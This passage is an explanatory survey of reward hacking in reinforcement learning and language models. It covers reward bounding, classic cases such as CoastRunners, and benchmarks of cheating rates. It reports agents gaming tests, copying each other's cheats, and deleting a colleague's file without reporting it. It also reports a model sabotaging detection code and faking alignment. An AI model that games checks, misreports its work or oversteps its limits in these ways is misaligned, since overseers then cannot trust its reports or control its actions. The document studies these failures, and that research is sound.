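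These results suggest that the tested models had light-tailed errors, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible answers. However, earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues had found that optimising small reward models eventually lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors depend on the true reward, which violates the independence premise. If so, light-tailed errors prevent the extreme failure, but the true reward still rises and then falls.

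### Bounding the reward

A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed bargain. If scores lie in an interval of width R, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in their average to

$$R\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

With R = 1 and 0.01 nats, the average can rise by at most 0.07, whatever errors the reward model makes. But a bound, like clipping, can itself misspecify the reward. Kwa and colleagues give the example of share trading, where profits really are heavy-tailed.

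Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested a bounded reward called Preference as Reward. It compares an answer's score with the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, written by the starting model:

$$r_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score} - \text{reference score})}}.$$

This S-shaped function is a sigmoid. Under the standard model of preferences, its value is the probability that the reward model assigns to the new answer being better than the reference. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. The curve is steepest at equal scores, where training starts, so early improvements increase the reward most. Once an answer is well ahead, raising its score further adds almost nothing to the reward. By default, Fu and colleagues average the function's value over ten reference answers, though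 a single reference worked nearly as well.

A model with two billion parameters was trained using PPO. Another language model judged whether its answers were better than those of the starting model, with an adjustment for length.

| Training reward | Win rate against the starting model | Length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
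| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Score from five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 1.3 |

The failure of clipping is consistent with the case for bounds, because this clipping range moves. Its upper limit rises with the running mean of the model's scores, so the reward is bounded at any moment, but not over the whole of training. In a separate test with a fixed ceiling, lowering the ceiling reduced the proxy reward and improved the win rate. But the moving range can't be the whole explanation for the failure, because rescaling by the running minimum and maximum also changes during training, and it worked well.

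It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from preventing reward hacking in the sense of Kwa and colleagues. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and very large rewards make those predictions unstable. A sigmoid would reduce this instability even if every score were correct. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit under GRPO, which has no critic, and consider this evidence that stabilising the critic is an important part of the effect. GRPO also scales scores within each group, so the training signal was already bounded. In the groups of five that they used, no answer's scaled score could exceed 2 in absolute value.

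The benefit also varied between models. On a second dataset, unshaped PPO training eventually collapsed for two larger models, while a third improved steadily with or without the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues add that their method does little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main advantage is that quality stays high for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right time. The training reward also levels off during this period, which developers can use as a practical signal to stop.

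### Why a bound does not correct the ranking

A sigmoid always increases with the score, so if the reward model scores a bad answer above a good one for the same prompt, the transformed reward is also higher for the bad answer. The three-answer example already has scores between 0 and 1, and its true reward still falls to 0.4. With a reference score of 0.55, the sigmoid turns the scores of A, B and C into 0.517, 0.483 and 0.522. The gaps between the scores are about a quarter of their original size, so dividing β by four reproduces the earlier table almost exactly.

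Like the compression of Atari rewards, the sigmoid can still change the ranking of whole policies. Suppose one policy always scores 1 above the reference, while another scores 10 above it on a fifth of prompts and equals it on the rest. The second has the higher average score, 2 against 1, but after the sigmoid the first has the higher average, 0.73 against 0.60. This reversal is an improvement if the scores of 10 are errors, but it is a new error if they reflect real achievements. The sigmoid gives the same result in both cases because it depends only on the score.

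Correcting the ranking requires new information about the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* asks people to compare runs of the proxy's current best policy with those of a reference policy. It then learns a correction to add to the proxy, and repeats this with the corrected reward. When the proxy ranks two runs differently from the person, the method favours lowering the rejected run's reward over raising the preferred run's, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

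The choice of runs matters because errors can be rare before training. In the three-answer example, two random answers from the starting model are one A and one C only about 2% of the time. After training on the proxy, the model always gives C, so comparing its answer with one from the starting model pairs C with A 49% of the time.

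## Observed behaviour under misspecified rewards

The best-known case of a misspecified reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game whose players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The agent received no direct reward for progress around the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

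Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score meant a good race, which is reasonable for people, who mostly want to finish and pick up targets on the way. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, much like the bonus that kept the bicycle agent riding in circles. Because the targets reappear, the agent can earn a positive total by following a closed loop, which no potential-based bonus allows. Circling also scored more than completing the course normally could have, so more training on the same reward would not have sent the agent to the finish line.

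### Nine proxies and larger networks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored the resulting policies on the true reward.

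| Task | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Did true reward fall? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
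| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the third traffic case, the agent controls a few cars that have to merge onto a busy highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The proxy reward, average speed, favours this. Suppose 19 cars travel at 30 metres per second while one waits, for an average speed of 28.5. If the waiting car merges and all 20 slow to 27, the average falls to 27. The proxy relied on average speed and average commute time improving together, as they usually do. But a stopped car can lower the average speed only a little, while its own commute, and therefore the average commute time, grows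 without limit.

The change from merging to blocking came abruptly as the networks grew. This differs from the rise-and-fall curve, which follows a single problem as optimisation increases. A developer could test several small networks, find that the proxy works well, and then lose much of the true reward by training a slightly larger one. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from smaller models will not catch every failure.

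The count of five out of nine depends on how one looks for failures. The Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement appears harmless in the table, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The count also depends on the choice of true reward. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they count as failures because the true reward is the patient's expected cost, at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. At those prices, a treatment becomes more expensive if it uses more than about 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevents, so a doctor might well prefer the proxy.

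A weak correlation between the proxy and true rewards does not explain the failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found that it was positive in most cases, including several where the true reward fell. It was negative only for the average-speed proxy.

One study tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, where its chance of rating a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one was under 60% (guessing would give 50%). The detector that did best on the pandemic task, with 88%, scored only 57% on one of the traffic tasks.

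### A bad reward or unfinished learning

An agent can also misbehave because it has not finished learning, and this can look similar to the effect of a misspecified reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this in a 25-cell grid with a goal eight steps from the start and two pits four steps away. The reward is normally 10 for entering the goal, −10 for entering a pit and −0.1 for any other step, with γ = 0.95. Both the goal and the pits end the episode. Jueng changed the pit reward to 5 in one experiment and 20 in another. Q-learning ended up entering a pit in all ten runs of both experiments.

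The best route to the goal is worth

$$0.95^7 \cdot 10 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) \approx 6.38,$$

and the best route to a pit with reward R is worth

$$0.95^3 R - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) \approx 0.857R - 0.285.$$

The pit and the goal are worth the same when the pit reward R is about 7.774. With a pit reward of 5, the pit is worth 4.0, so the best policy still goes to the goal. The agent doesn't find this policy because the pits are closer and end the episode, so it rarely gets far enough to learn what the goal is worth. With a pit reward of 20, the pit is worth 16.86 and entering it is the best policy. Jueng admits first mistaking the case with a reward of 5 for reward hacking.

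To tell the cases apart, Jueng ran value iteration on the reward as written and compared the resulting policy with the one the agent had learned. An agent that enters the pit has failed to optimise its reward if the best policy avoids the pit, but if the best policy also enters it, the agent has succeeded and the reward is wrong. Q-learning's convergence theorem guarantees that, with enough exploration, the first agent will eventually prefer the goal and the second will keep choosing the pit, so the second needs a corrected reward.

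The first case required both a flawed reward and limited exploration, so "exploration failure" is a slightly incomplete name for it. With the original penalty of 10, the same algorithm reached the goal with the same amount of exploration. The edited reward didn't make the pit optimal, but it made the pit attractive enough to trap an agent that was still learning.

Both causes also seem to be at work in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026). A robot has to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells with no visible dirt, so dirt hidden under a rug goes undetected. Over 20 layouts, a hand-written policy that hid the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and disposed of nothing, while an honest one averaged 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 pieces. The sensor's reward is therefore almost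 the same for both, and hiding dirt takes a single action, whereas disposal takes a long sequence that random exploration seldom completes. After 500 training episodes on this reward, a deep Q-network hid two pieces and disposed of none. Osei also tested a penalty for hiding or abandoning dirt, which required knowing both ways of cheating, combined with some demonstrations of honest cleaning. With these additions, the network hid none and disposed of two.

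Nobody can run value iteration on a large language model's task, because each possible text is a separate state and there are far too many. A developer can still compare the rewards that particular behaviours receive. If an honest solution scores higher than the cheat the model used, the model has not fully optimised its reward, although some other cheat might score higher still. If the cheat outscores every honest solution anyone can find, as in the boat race, the reward is probably at fault.

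### Cheating rates in current models

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. Some are welcome surprises, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo, and others are exploits. Dharna and colleagues argue that models trained on internet-scale data still find such exploits and can be better at finding them than older systems. But people record these cases because they are striking, so a collection can't show how often they happen.

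The reward-hacking benchmark in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

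These figures describe behaviour at test time. Pan and colleagues trained agents on a known bad reward and watched what they learned, whereas Gray Swan tests finished models whose training rewards are mostly not public. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than gaining proxy reward. According to Faisal, the definition covers interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a limit. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it. A badly designed training reward or poor judgement could cause that. NIST, the US standards agency, traces cheating on evaluations back to reward hacking in training, but a test-time rate doesn't show which reward is responsible.

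The rates also depend on the tasks and on how well the tester detects cheating. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, and the lowest rate was 0%. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warn that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, so they plant loopholes that a program can reliably detect an agent using. The British government's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to read what models did during its evaluations, and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

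### How cheating spreads between agents

Rates of reward hacking at test time can change a great deal when agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring their code to that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Only an agent that cheated could pass every test, so it is easy to work out what the score rewards.

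When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, stating that the system labels code as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of the single agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

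Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating also rose in the other OpenAI models and in two small open models. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid considers whether the label acts as permission or agents learn a working method from the cheat, and the evidence partly supports both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and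 82% copied an accepted one.

Cheating also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The effect therefore depended mostly on the text in the agent's context. No model's weights changed in these experiments, so the agents were not learning from reward in the sense of the convergence theorems.

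Vaid then placed one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one. This is weaker evidence that cheating neighbours cause agents to cheat than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid assigned only the first cheater in each network. The spread also depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second one.

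### Wider effects of learning to hack

Cheating that a model learns in training changes its weights, so it can persist across conversations. In 2024, Anthropic studied in a controlled setting how exploiting flawed tasks could in principle develop into more serious misbehaviour. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used extra training documents or a prompt to tell a pretrained model about ways to cheat. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of the company's real coding tasks, which they knew were vulnerable because a model could pass the checks without solving the task.

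As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also misbehaved in ways that training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. After standard safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

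One remedy left the reward unchanged. With a training prompt stating that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. A theorem about the reward function alone could not predict this difference, since cheating on the coding tasks has the same value with or without that prompt.

The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has such effects, because MacDiarmid and colleagues chose vulnerable tasks and gave the model a head start. The head start may itself have contributed to the effects. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which training on documents that discussed a model's tendency to hack, without demonstrating it, could raise or lower the amount of hacking.

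### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that it is usually a mistake to describe an agent like the boat as wanting points. Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Turner also argues that reward is a mechanism that changes the agent, or "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", rather than a measure of how good an outcome is.

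In the policy-gradient formula, the return sets the size of each update, but the network does not have to receive the return as an input. If a robot earns reward for putting away rubbish, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Those computations do not have to represent reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example from earlier work, in which an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Both behaviours earn the same reward in training, so the reward does not distinguish them. The boat could likewise be circling in the lagoon out of something like habit or in pursuit of score, and moving the targets would be a better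 test of which. Jueng's agent with a pit reward of 5 settled on a policy worth 4.0 when 6.38 was available. This supports part of Turner's case by showing that training on a reward does not by itself produce an agent that maximises it.

Critics mostly dispute how widely the argument applies. It concerns methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. An agent that plans by computing which actions earn the most reward, for example with value iteration, clearly does optimise reward. Language models are hard to classify because developers often train them with policy-gradient methods, but the models can also reason in words about what a grader is likely to reward. Some critics add that few researchers ever believed that agents pursue reward by definition. Others think that whether an agent pursues reward depends on the algorithm and the training.

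Another reply accepts Turner's mechanism but, unlike Turner, concludes that it could lead capable agents to pursue reward. If a model faces thousands of different tasks, working out what each grader rewards may be the only strategy that helps with all of them. Training would then strengthen that strategy like any other. On this view, whether a model pursues reward is an empirical question.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tried to measure whether a model sides with its grader or with OpenAI's leadership when their preferences conflict. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred code style A and the leadership preferred style B. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is the percentage of the time the first copy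 uses style A minus the percentage for the second copy. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 points. A model that always sided with the grader would have a gap of 100, and one that always sided with the leadership would have a gap of −100.

They applied this to successive checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise as reinforcement learning went on, but the gap stayed small when neither party was the grader. A later test measured honesty when the grader rewarded either completing a task at any cost or admitting failure. The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early checkpoint's on which of these it believed the grader rewarded.

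Nobody knows the true disposition of a real model, so Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to have a known one. Training one open model to hack rewards raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points. They also trained three models to please the user, the grader or the leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified the favoured party each time.

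These results count against a strong reading of Turner's prediction, which says that reinforcement learning would leave a model indifferent to what its grader rewards. They do not refute the prediction as Turner states it, because the measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. Only the first would contradict Turner. The method also measures reward-seeking, which is different from reward hacking. A model can cheat out of narrow habit without considering the grader, and a model that does consider the grader may behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

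Vaid's results are similarly mixed. A single sentence about what the system accepts led many agents to cheat, as one would expect if they were pursuing acceptance. But many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, which agents pursuing only acceptance would have had little reason to do.
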